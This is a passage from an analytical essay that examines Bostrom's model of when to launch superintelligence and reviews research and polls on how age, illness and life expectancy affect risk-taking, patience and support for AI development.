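### Should the old, sick and poor get priority?

No single launch date is best for everybody. Bostrom thinks the poor and miserable, like the old and sick, should prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that people in rich countries have more years left in which to wait, on average, because they live longer.

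A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and so would launch earlier. How much earlier depends partly on whether old people count as badly off. They do if we judge by years left to live. If we judge by years already lived, the young are worse off, and the launch should be later.

Bostrom rejects giving people priority because they have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them reach 50. The child doesn't seem to have the stronger claim just because he has lived less. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans and give priority to people whose lives will be shorter overall. In rich countries this again favours the old, because people now around 80 will probably live shorter lives than today's children, who will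 benefit from decades of medical progress.

I don't think this settles the matter, because Bostrom's weights depend on how long people would live without AI. A failed launch would kill the child at ten and an 80-year-old at 80, so the child would be much worse off by total lifespan. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would have a strong reason to avoid deaths at ten, and could want a later launch than someone who gives no priority to anyone.

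The "full cup" view also favours delay. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living far beyond 70 adds little. On this view, the young have decades to lose, while the old gain little from extra years, though they could still gain from better ones. Bostrom replies that this confuses age with the illness, pain and loneliness that now come with it. He again cites the hospital patients aged 80 and over, who were more reluctant to trade time for better health than the people making decisions for them thought. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time.

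That is decent evidence that many old people don't think they have lived long enough. But an 80-year-old can want more life and still believe that a child's first 70 years matter more than another 70 of their own. This belief is weaker than thinking they have lived long enough, but it still justifies a longer wait for safer AI.

### Living longer without superintelligence

Lower death rates would make waiting less dangerous for everyone. Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligent AI. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk was minimal, because no more people would die during that wait than die in under ten years today. This would apply even before the treatments existed, as long as people were confident that they were coming.

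Lower death rates would change the preferred wait most for the old. Under the waiting rule, in the 20 per cent example, an 80-year-old with the death rates of a 65-year-old would want to wait three or four years instead of not at all. With the death rates of a 40-year-old, they would want to wait 14 years. Longevity research that doesn't rely on frontier AI might therefore improve safety by giving the oldest decision makers less reason to hurry. The research would be worthwhile even if none of them thinks this way.

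If death rates fell, how much longer people would wait for safer AI would depend on what else they care about. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and a 3 per cent discount rate, Bostrom's best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as the capability for superintelligence arrived. At a 1.5 per cent discount rate, it would be about 15 years. Even people who no longer died might eventually want to launch superintelligence if they were somewhat impatient and expected a much better life afterwards.

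But a treatment that arrives in 20 years would come too late for most people who are 80 now. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, and his basic model leaves them out. He considers them more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. He thinks AI is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them in the near term, for example by spreading bioweapons or provoking a war. If death rates doubled when the capability arrived, the best pause for a 20 per cent risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

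### Future generations, consent and policy

Critics have mostly attacked the decision to count only people who are alive now. One commenter on Bostrom's forum post compared this to advising someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing other people to do so. The commenter added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that falling birth rates suggest most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

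Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this is the correct moral view. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, like one group in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but the dates are still sensitive to what he left out.

The waiting times are sensitive to how much people care about humanity's survival, and an old person doesn't have to be extremely altruistic to want a delay. Suppose an 80-year-old cares about humanity's survival exactly as much as about their own chance of a rejuvenated life. A fall in the risk then counts twice for them, which raises the left side of the waiting rule from 2.5 to 5 per cent. That is just above their death rate of 4.6 per cent, so they would wait a few months. If they cared about humanity's survival four times as much, they would wait five or six years.

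Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A critic on the forum similarly complained that in the comparison with surgery, a social planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom answered that one can study the costs and benefits of a choice without settling who should make it.

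But a surgical patient risks only their own life. In the 20 per cent example, an 80-year-old who launched AI on their own best date would impose that risk on a ten-year-old. The child would do best to wait about 25 years, until the risk was below 2 per cent. Even if both were entirely selfish and agreed on every fact, the child would have good reason to refuse the earlier launch.

The last worry is that powerful people will take the models literally. Haggstrom says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he fears it will encourage Amodei in particular. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever someone objects. A forum critic predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for going faster. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying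 on message.

The paper states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. One reason to take that warning seriously is that the eight-month delay assumes the death rate of a 74-year-old, so a government that adopted it as policy would be treating its whole population as if they were that age.

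## Do people take fewer risks as they age, and does that hold for AI?

Self-interest can make an older person either bolder or more cautious about AI than a younger one, depending on how soon the benefits come. Real people may not follow either calculation. Older people usually report being less willing to take risks than younger people do, the opposite of what the claim about short time horizons implies. In a daily American survey, however, older people have lately supported AI development slightly more than younger people.

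### Separating age from birth year

A gap between old and young in a single survey may be a cohort effect, for example if growing up in hard times made the older group cautious for life. Researchers can instead interview the same people for many years, but then they face period effects, which are changes that affect everyone at a particular time. A German who answered at 44 in 2004 and at 51 in 2011 had aged seven years but also lived through a financial crisis.

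More data does not solve this, because age always equals survey year minus birth year. Suppose willingness to take risks falls by 0.02 units with each year of age. Researchers would see the same answers if ageing had no effect, everyone became 0.02 units more cautious with each calendar year, and people born each year were 0.02 units bolder than those born the year before. Researchers have to assume something about the world to choose between the two explanations.

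Dohmen, Falk and colleagues assume in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (2015; journal version 2017) that the calendar year matters because of the state of the economy. They therefore replace the survey year with GDP growth, which rises and falls instead of following a steady trend. This lets them estimate the effects of age and birth year separately.

The Dutch data consist of 35,173 sets of answers from 1993 to 2011 to six statements about money, such as whether the person would borrow to make a profitable investment. The German data consist of 120,837 answers from 2004 to 2011 to one question asking people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In both countries, willingness to take risks falls by about 0.023 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) with each year of age. The decline is steady until about 65 and slower afterwards.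 Over ten years, the decline is 0.23 standard deviations, about half the difference between men and women.

The decline also appears with several other methods, though its size varies. When Dohmen and colleagues look only at how the same individuals change over time, they find a similar decline in Germany and a smaller one in the Netherlands. To check whether older people might simply see more danger in the same situation, they also looked at a German experiment with real money and stated odds, which leave little room for differences in risk perception. Older people again took fewer risks.

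The Dutch results also include a cohort effect that partly hides the effect of ageing. At any given age, people born later were less willing to take risks, by about 0.011 standard deviations per birth year. Ageing alone would make a 75-year-old about 0.74 standard deviations less willing to take risks than a 40-year-old, but because the 75-year-old was born earlier, the difference in any one year is only about 0.35. The smaller figure is the better guide to leaders in office today, who differ in birth year as well as age.

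The same economists tested whether time horizons explain the decline. In a 2005 survey, Germans reported how often they considered the future one, five and ten years ahead when making decisions. Adjusting for their answers barely changed the age pattern. This is a weak test, because how often people think about the future doesn't measure how long they expect to live. Planning horizons also hardly varied with age before 60, and about seven in ten people in the main German data were younger than that.

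### Money, work and health

Someone who avoids shares may still smoke or ride a motorcycle. *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Lifespan* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016) followed people in the same German panel between 2004 and 2014. It used general ratings from 44,076 people and ratings for particular kinds of risk from 11,903. *Changes in risk attitudes vary across domains throughout the life course* (Murray, Neyse and Schröder, 2023) also used the panel and separated age from period and cohort much as Dohmen and colleagues had.

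| Kind of risk | Josef: older compared with younger people | Josef: the same people over ten years | Murray: effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Lower | Falls | Little change |
| Money | Lower | Almost no change | Falls |
| Work | Lower | Falls | Falls |
| Leisure | Lower | Falls | Falls, mostly before 50 |
| Health | Lower | Almost no change | Little change |
| Trusting others | Slightly lower | Almost no change | Little change |

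Work and leisure are the only areas in which every comparison shows a clear fall in risk tolerance with age. Results for money differ between studies, perhaps because Josef and colleagues did not adjust for period effects and their ten years included a financial crisis and a recovery. The practical effect is modest either way. Murray and colleagues calculate that the change in financial attitudes over ten years of age would reduce investment in shares by 2.8 per cent, or by only 0.04 per cent if they use general attitudes instead.

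The disagreement over general willingness to take risks is harder to explain, because all three teams used the same panel and the same question. They disagree most about people over 60, who matter most to the claim about old leaders. Dohmen and colleagues find that willingness keeps falling after 65, but more slowly. Josef and colleagues find that the fall speeds up again after about 60, while Murray and colleagues find a slight rise. Any claim about how general risk tolerance changes between 60 and 80 therefore deserves little weight.

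Of the risks in the table, health risks are the closest to an AI catastrophe, because people who take them are staking their remaining years. Neither team finds that willingness to take health risks rises with age, as it should if having less to lose makes people bolder. Comparisons between old and young could mislead because, as Josef and colleagues suggest, the boldest people may die early and leave more cautious survivors. But the people they followed for ten years barely changed either. This counts against the claim that having less to lose makes people bolder, though not decisively. The same icy path is more dangerous at 80 than at 40, so a person could become more accepting of danger without taking up riskier habits.

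*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023), a broader review by Yunrui Liu and colleagues, confirms the average decline. It combines 26 longitudinal samples covering 187,733 people in 19 countries. Bagaïni's doctoral thesis, *Measuring Risk Preference* (2023), contains the full study and reports declines of 0.08 to 0.18 standard deviations per decade, depending on the kind of risk. The declines are again steepest for work and leisure, and smaller for health and money.

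At those rates, two people 35 years apart in age would differ on average by 0.28 to 0.63 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen 75-year-old would still be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen 40-year-old 33 to 42 per cent of the time. A leader's age is therefore a poor guide to their appetite for risk, even before accounting for the unusual way people become leaders.

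One international result does fit the claim that short horizons make people bolder. *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* uses answers from 147,118 people in 77 countries. Willingness to take risks falls with age in the vast majority of these countries, but it is higher where life is harder, for example where infant mortality is high. People in such places can generally expect shorter lives, which might make them more willing to take risks. This is only weak evidence, though, because poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways.

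### Choices between gambles

Questionnaires record how people see themselves, and an old man who calls himself cautious may be comparing himself with his youth. Experimenters avoid this problem by offering people a choice, such as $20 for certain or an even chance of $50. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Economic Preferences*, combined 193 results from such experiments, with 39,832 participants. The correlation between age and risk-taking was −0.02, so age accounted for about 0.04 per cent of the variation in people's choices.

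One of the theories tested was socioemotional selectivity theory, the best-known psychological theory of shrinking time horizons. It holds that as people see less future ahead of them, they care more about the present and about other people. Psychologists usually take it to predict less risk-taking in old age, which runs against the idea that older leaders would be reckless. But the experiments give that prediction little support, since they show almost no overall change in risk-taking with age.

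Age differences in risk taking depend somewhat on the task. When every option offers a gain, older people are slightly more cautious, with a correlation of −0.06 between age and risk taking. Bagaïni and colleagues found no reliable age difference for gambles that involve only losses or a mixture of gains and losses. A bet on AI is a mixed gamble, because people would be risking the lives they already have for a chance at better or longer ones. An earlier meta-analysis suggested that age matters more when people must learn the odds from experience, but Bagaïni and colleagues did not find strong support for this after adding newer studies.

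A single experiment can make old people look far more cautious than young people, even though the pooled results show almost no age difference. Josef and colleagues report an experiment in which 433 Germans chose between a lottery and a guaranteed sum. On average, those aged 18 to 30 gave up the lottery only when the guaranteed sum reached about €94, while those aged 70 to 85 gave it up at about €45.

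It isn't clear whether to trust the questionnaires or the gambles. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, reports that people's choices between gambles are much less consistent over time than their descriptions of themselves. The gambles may therefore miss a real age difference. People's scores on the two kinds of measure are also only weakly related, and Bagaïni finds in the thesis that this inconsistency does not explain the weak relationship. The two may measure different things, in which case we can't safely use either to predict how people would treat a small chance of human extinction.

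### Support for AI in a daily survey

Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University (not the economist Charles Jones), asks 11 American adults every day how strongly they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" (*Support for AI Development*, 2026). Answers run from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). Between 18 April 2024 and 31 May 2026, 8,551 people took part. Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days, peaked around April 2025, and was 0.46 in the last 30 days.

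Respondents also answered the German panel's question about general willingness to take risks. Each extra point on its 0-to-10 scale is associated with 0.203 points more support for AI. People who are not at all willing to take risks are roughly neutral about AI, while those who are very willing think it should go ahead. This suggests that attitudes to risk affect opinions of AI, though confident or optimistic people might score high on both.

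Support also rises with age, by 0.04 points per decade. That is odd if people become less willing to take risks as they age, because less willing people support AI less, but a fairly small opposing effect would explain it. Suppose that willingness to take risks falls by 0.17 points per decade among Jones's respondents, the rate Josef and colleagues found when they compared Germans of different ages. This would lower support for AI by about 0.035 points per decade (0.17 × 0.203), so something else about older people would have to raise it by about 0.075. Between ages 40 and 75, this opposing effect would add up to 0.26 points, well under half the difference between men and women in Jones's survey.

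Support has also fallen faster among the young. The yearly decline is 0.092 points smaller for each extra decade of age. Combined with the average of 0.04 points per decade, this implies that each extra decade was associated with about 0.06 points less support in April 2024 but about 0.14 points more by May 2026, with the reversal around the end of 2024. These figures are rough because they assume a steady trend, but Jones confirms that the positive link with age "only emerged late in the series".

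Younger Americans turned against AI too quickly for life horizons to explain the change. A 75-year-old had about 12 years left to live when the survey began and has only slightly fewer now. Risk tolerance also changes too slowly over a lifetime to account for the shift, which still needs another explanation.

### Why younger Americans turned against AI

Fear for jobs is the most obvious reason. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73 per cent of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports 63 per cent among people aged 65 and over, up five points. This expectation rose more among the young, whose support for AI also fell faster. Axios also cites a poll in which 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they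 or someone they knew had lost a job to AI.

Retired people have no job to lose, but retirement can't explain much of Jones's result, because only 412 of his 8,551 respondents were 65 or over. Most of the pattern must come from differences among people of working age. According to Pew, adults under 30 are now only as likely to expect job losses as those aged 30 to 64. Young people may have become more hostile because their expectations worsened faster, or because they expect to bear more of the losses.

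Other polls conflict on whether young people are the most worried about jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Generation Z is the most pessimistic group. But in a survey by CBS News (2026) and YouGov two months later, younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job cuts. CBS suggests this may be because younger people know AI better.

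Familiarity with AI explains the age gap in support poorly. Younger people use AI more, so if using it made people favour it, they should be its strongest supporters. Gallup (2026) reports that familiarity and negative opinions have both grown in every age group. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. The rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest of any age group. Heavy use may have made some young people dislike AI, but the poll doesn't test that.

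Older people also don't seem to expect larger economic benefits. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 45 per cent of adults under 30 think it likely that AI will bring economic gains for everyone, compared with fewer than a third of those aged 45 and over. Medical benefits might matter more to older people, as they do in Bostrom's calculations, but this question covers only economic gains.

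Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) describes younger adults as more negative about AI's impact over the next 20 years and older adults as more unsure. Someone who doesn't know what AI will do may mildly agree that development should continue without having seen a danger and accepted it.

Politics could explain part of the age gap, because older Americans lean Republican. In Jones's survey, Republicans began to support AI more than Democrats did in December 2024, just after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The link with age seems to have reversed around the same time. Jones analyses age and party separately, but he publishes all the answers, so another researcher could check whether age still matters among people of the same party.

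The last possibility is that Jones's older respondents are unusual. He recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, in his case 30 cents. People over 65 who do this are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. In Pew's more representative survey, people aged 65 and over were the most worried. Axios reports that 59 per cent of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 and 47 per cent of those aged 50 to 64.

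Other polls show no steady trend with age either. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), from Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, reports the share of each age group more convinced by a statement about AI's risks than by one about its benefits. The share is 60 per cent at ages 18 to 24, 37 per cent at 25 to 34, 48 per cent at 35 to 54, 54 per cent at 55 to 69 and 53 per cent at 70 and over. The largest gap is between the two youngest groups, so combining them would hide it.

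Together, the polls do not show that Americans become more favourable to AI as they age. Young people's opinions of AI have worsened quickly, probably partly because of jobs, and Jones's sample may exaggerate how favourable older people are. The apparent conflict between caution in old age and support for AI may disappear in a survey that represents older people better.

### Fear of extinction and support for a pause

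AI development covers everything from chatbots to superintelligence, so support for it is a rough measure of how much existential risk people would accept. A 2023 YouGov poll came closer by asking about extinction. It found that 62 per cent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Younger people also thought extinction was more likely, but the age gap was larger for concern than for perceived likelihood.

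This is the best polling evidence for the claim that older people mind catastrophe less because they have less to lose. If beliefs about the odds do not explain the whole gap, some of it may reflect how much people care about the outcome. But a cohort effect could produce the same gap, because people who have heard predictions of nuclear war since childhood may have stopped worrying about the end of the world. Also, if people are unconcerned about a danger, that does not necessarily mean they would accept more of it in return for a benefit.

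Americans of different ages hardly differ on whether AI is advancing too quickly, which is the poll question closest to what leaders must decide. The Washington Stand (2026) quotes Pew's finding that between 61 and 65 per cent of every age group think it is. This suggests that older people's lower concern about AI does not make them more willing to accept faster development. The polls on concern and pace are three years apart, but young people have become more negative about AI since 2023, which should have widened any gap between age groups.

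Opinions about a pause depend heavily on how the question is worded. Jones concludes from his respondents' mild support for further development that they do not yet want to pause it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults would support an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The same person could give both answers if they want AI development to continue eventually, but only after proof of safety. Mild support for AI in Jones's survey, at any age, is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would accept a dangerous launch.

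People can also think extinction likely without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. This gap would be evidence of risk tolerance only if these voters accept the risk. They may instead feel they can do nothing about it, or have given the pollster an answer they do not fully believe.

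Pollsters could learn more by asking people the highest chance of failure they would accept from AI that would immediately add 20 healthy years to everyone's life if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. If people were purely self-interested, those with 12 years left to live would accept almost twice the risk that those with 40 years left would, a difference large enough for even a small survey to detect. Asking the same people about AI that only made them richer would help show whether the older ones were responding to the extra years or were more willing to gamble in general.

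## Do age and illness make people less patient?

A leader with no taste for risk might still accept a dangerous launch because they do not want to wait for a safer one. If people become less patient as they age, old and young leaders would disagree about when to launch even more than their different death rates would lead them to. Most experiments show no decline in patience over most of adult life. But patience may fall after about 70, and people who expect shorter lives invest less in the future.

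### Turning choices into a discount rate

Researchers usually measure patience by offering people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine choosing between $2,500 in a year and $1,250 now. Anyone who preferred to wait was then offered $1,875 now. If they took it, the next immediate offer fell to $1,563. After six choices, the researchers could estimate the immediate sum each person valued as much as $2,500 in a year.

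Suppose someone values $2,500 in a year the same as $2,000 now. They want an extra $500 to wait, so their yearly discount rate is 25 per cent. The chance of dying explains little of a rate that high. If money were worthless to people after death and they had no other reason to prefer money now, an 80-year-old American, with a yearly death rate of 4.6 per cent, would value $2,500 in a year at $2,385 now. A 40-year-old would value it at about $2,495. The rest of the discount must have other causes, such as pure time preference, a need for cash or doubt that the money will arrive.

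The same choice can imply different values for more distant rewards, depending on the discounting formula. *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making* gives the two usual formulas. In exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value every year. In hyperbolic discounting, its value is A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount, D the delay and k the discount rate, so the proportion lost each year shrinks over time. Someone with a 25 per cent annual rate would value $2,500 in ten years at $268 under the exponential formula and $714 under the hyperbolic one. Hyperbolic-type curves fitted the average answers well in every age group that Wan and colleagues studied.

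### Why patience might fall near the end of life

The risk of dying before a reward arrives should affect patience much more over long delays than short ones. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 40 per cent chance of living another ten years, compared with about 97 per cent for a 40-year-old. If they had no heirs and discounted only for the risk of death, the older person would value $30,000 in ten years at about $12,000 today, and the younger at about $29,000.

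Evolutionary theorists add that a reward is worth more at some stages of life than at others. Lu and Wang, in *A Normative Model of Delay Discounting Across the Lifespan*, set the discount rate equal to the death rate, minus the yearly growth in fertility, minus the yearly growth in what parents invest in their children. Young adults should become more patient as they approach the years when resources would most help them raise a family. Later, fertility and parental investment decline while the death rate rises, so patience should fall. For example, if the death rate is 2 per cent a year and the two growth rates add up to minus 3 per cent, the discount rate is 5 per cent.

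Lu and Wang ran this model with 7,560 combinations of assumptions and usually found that discounting was high in youth, lowest in midlife and high again in old age. They also tested it on 401 people, but the average age was 30 and the oldest was 57, so they could not tell whether discounting rises in old age.

Socioemotional selectivity theory, the psychological account of shrinking horizons, also predicts that people with little time left will be impatient, favouring immediate, emotionally meaningful rewards over distant plans that may never benefit them. On this theory, an old man might wait for a larger cheque but not for a visit from his daughter. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, tested this in a laboratory with 120 people aged 22 to 96. Older people discounted more when the choice was about how to use their time,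 but not when it was about money. The study is small, but extra years of healthy life are more like time than money, so experiments with money could miss the kind of impatience that matters most for AI.

### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, disagree about how age affects discounting. *Temporal discounting across adulthood* (Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues, 2022) found no reliable link between the two. *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reported that discounting falls until about age 50 and then rises. The curve was steeper among people with shorter life expectancies, as the mortality explanation predicts. Bagaïni and colleagues, whose work on gambles found almost no age difference, published a third set of results on patience.

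| | Seaman and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 37 studies, 104,737 people | 178 effect sizes from 105 articles | 50 articles, 115,496 people |
| Ages | Adults | About 7 to 83 | Adults |
| Average link between age and discounting | −0.068 | −0.059 | −0.04 |
| Shape | Little sign of a curve | Lowest near 50 | Straight-line trend only |

The three averages hardly differ. All are slightly negative, which means older people are a little more patient, and even the largest accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in people's choices. The disagreement is about the shape of the relationship between age and patience. A straight line fitted to a U-shaped relationship is nearly flat, and a study that compares 25-year-olds with 75-year-olds could find no difference even if 50-year-olds were more patient than both.

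Some of the curve comes from including children, whom Seaman and colleagues left out. *Discounting of Delayed Rewards* (Green, Fry and Myerson, 1994) found the highest discount rates among children and the lowest among older adults. But including children can explain only why discounting falls early in life, and the claim about old leaders depends on whether it rises again after 50.

Lu and colleagues found that rise partly by comparing studies of people at different ages. Those studies also differ in country, income and method, and any of these differences could distort the curve. Lu and colleagues got a similar curve when they used 58 of the effect sizes to estimate how the age trend changes over life. Seaman and colleagues had individual answers from 12 data sets, which allowed a cleaner comparison of people who took the same test, and they found little sign of a curve. If discounting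 does rise between 50 and 70, the rise is probably too small to help much in judging how patient a particular leader is.

### After 70

The evidence that people become less patient with age is stronger among the very old. Huffman, Maurer and Mitchell (2016), in *Time Discounting and Economic Decision-making among the Elderly*, studied how much extra money older Americans wanted in return for waiting. The rate they required rose by about one standard deviation between ages 70 and 85, a large change compared with the tiny averages in the meta-analyses.

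People with serious, life-shortening illnesses required annual returns 11 to 30 per cent higher than others did in order to wait. Someone who would otherwise want 25 per cent a year would want about 28 to 32 per cent. An illness that added 2 to 6 percentage points to the yearly chance of death would produce the same increase, even if pure time preference stayed the same, so the effect is about as large as self-interest would predict.

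Some of the impatience of the very old may come from cognitive decline rather than a short horizon, since people with dementia or Alzheimer's disease required rates 35 per cent above average. An 85-year-old in good mental health may be much more patient than the average for that age. *Time discounting and economic decision-making in the older population*, the published version of the work, also links a wish to leave money to heirs with greater patience.

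As with risk-taking, early deaths could distort comparisons of patience between age groups. Huffman and colleagues found that impatient people look after their health less, so those who reach old age may have been unusually patient all along.

### Why income matters

Age may not affect patience among people with high incomes. *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80. In households with incomes below $50,000, the younger group discounted future rewards more steeply. In households above $80,000, age made no difference. The researchers suggest that money worries make people impatient and that older people, who tend to be emotionally steadier, cope with them better. People with high incomes have fewer such worries at any age.

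The same team repeated the test in 2026 with 596 people aged 20 to 80, sums of up to $30,000 and delays of up to ten years. Older people were again more patient, even though the oldest group had an average age of 71, when an American has about a three in four chance of living another ten years. If death rates alone determined the answers, that group would have valued a payment in ten years about a quarter less than people in their early forties did.

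Age again had no effect on patience in the highest income group. But the difference between income groups was not statistically significant, and only 26 people aged 65 to 80 had household incomes above $80,000. Anxiety and depression did not explain the pattern this time, which weakens the theory about money worries. When people were grouped by education, patience increased with age only among college graduates. AI leaders and investors are mostly rich and highly educated, so the income result suggests that age will not affect their patience, while the education result suggests that the older ones will be more patient.

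An AI catastrophe would be a loss, and people often treat future losses differently from future gains. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed monetary losses*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2025) asked 594 people about payments that would be due up to ten years later. People who heavily discount such losses prefer to postpone them, even if they end up paying more. Discounting fell between the ages of 35 and 65 and then stayed about the same until 80. The age difference was larger for large losses than for small ones. Older people gave more weight to a large future loss, although they were less likely to live long enough to pay it.

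### When people expect shorter or longer lives

Huntington's disease provides a better test of the effects of a short horizon than any comparison of old and young people. It is a fatal inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who started with the same risk, some of whom turned out to have the disease and some of whom did not.

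People with the mutation completed less education and job training. The researchers estimate that a 10 per cent shorter life expectancy lowers college attendance by about 10 per cent, for example from 50 to 45 per cent. Data on smoking and cancer screening suggest that people with shorter expected lives also invest less in their health. Early symptoms might make studying harder for some people with the mutation, but would not obviously cause them to skip cancer screening.

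These people may not have become less patient in the strict sense. A degree pays off over a career, so it is worth less to someone who expects a short one, however patient they are. But the result supports the claim that people consider how long they are likely to live when they make decisions. The choice resembles waiting for safer AI, since both mean giving up something now for a benefit that only people who live long enough will receive.

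In Malawi, researchers could study the opposite change. AIDS had greatly shortened lives there, and in June 2004 the government began providing free antiretroviral treatment at nine clinics. By the end of 2010, nearly 300 clinics offered it. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler measured how far people lived by road from the nearest clinic with the drugs. They then compared changes in behaviour after treatment arrived between people living nearer and farther away. The two groups had followed similar trends until then.

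Living half as far from a clinic, a difference of about 6 kilometres for the average person, had these effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| How much longer people expected to live | 6 years more |
| Share of people with any savings | 10 percentage points higher |
| Yearly spending on each child's education | $2.50 more |
| Children's schooling | 0.3 years more |

The changes were about as large among people without HIV, so better health from taking the drugs cannot explain them. People without HIV still had reason to expect longer lives, because they were less likely to die of AIDS. Reported earnings did not rise, so higher income does not seem to explain the changes either. Baranov and Kohler accept that relief from the stress of the epidemic may have contributed.

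The increase in savings is informative because economic theory does not predict whether people who expect to live longer will save more or less. People who expect to reach old age need money for it, but people who expect more healthy working years may need to save less. The extra schooling is harder to interpret because treatment lengthened the children's expected lives as well as their parents'. Parents may have invested more because their children had more years in which to benefit, and the parents' own horizons may have mattered less.

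### Illness and risk

Decker and Schmitz (2015), in *Health Shocks and Risk Aversion*, found that people became less willing to take risks after a serious decline in health, which is the opposite of what we would expect if having less to lose made people bolder. They used the same German panel as the studies of risk and age, whose interviewers also measured some people's grip strength. Weak grip is a sign of poor general health, and a steep decline predicts earlier death. They counted a loss of at least 25 per cent of grip strength in two years as a health shock, and found 514 shocks among 10,034 observations.

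People who suffer such shocks are older and less healthy to begin with, so the researchers compared them with people who had been similar two years earlier in age, health, income and willingness to take risks. After a shock, willingness to take risks was 0.254 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale. This is about 11 per cent of a standard deviation, roughly the change that Dohmen and colleagues associate with five years of ageing.

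Measures of health other than grip strength gave similar results. A new diagnosis of a condition such as cancer, stroke or diabetes lowered willingness to take risks by 0.094 points, and a lasting fall in self-rated health lowered it by 0.162 points. Earlier studies in other countries were less consistent. Decker and Schmitz cite one that found no clear effect among older Americans, and another that found people were more cautious after family misfortunes, including illness, in Vietnam but not in Thailand.

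Fear may explain the caution, since people in laboratory experiments take fewer risks when they are frightened. A weaker body also makes many ordinary risks more dangerous. Losing grip strength is much less alarming than learning that one has a year to live, and many people in the study may not have expected to die sooner. We can therefore learn little from the study about people who are dying, but it is evidence against the idea that declining health generally makes people reckless.

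Illness may therefore make people both less patient and more cautious. Impatience would lead them to favour launching a dangerous AI early, while caution would lead them to wait, and no experiment has measured which would matter more. A sick leader might urgently want medical treatments from AI but still refuse to accept a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to get them.

### From money to catastrophe

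Experiments on discounting are more reliable than their imaginary rewards might suggest. Seaman and colleagues found that the link between age and discounting was about the same for real and hypothetical money, and for delays of days, weeks, months or years. But AI decisions have consequences over many decades, and small choices are a poor guide to how people weigh those. The same answer about $2,500 fits both an exponential and a hyperbolic formula with a discount rate of 25 per cent a year. Yet the exponential formula gives a benefit 50 years away one 70,000th of the weight of a benefit today, while the hyperbolic formula gives it about one fourteenth.

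In Wan and colleagues' experiments, larger sums made the age difference smaller for gains but larger for losses. An AI launch could bring an enormous gain or an enormous loss, so we also can't safely assume that age differences will grow or shrink steadily as the stakes rise.

Money is also a weak test of patience because people can borrow it. Someone who can borrow at 5 per cent should choose $2,500 in a year over anything less than $2,381 now, even if they want to spend the money tonight, because they can borrow $2,381 and repay it with the $2,500. A rich 80-year-old and a rich 40-year-old might therefore give the same answer because they have the same access to credit, but neither can borrow extra years of life. The lack of an age difference among people with high incomes is thus weak evidence that rich old leaders would wait patiently for AI medicine.

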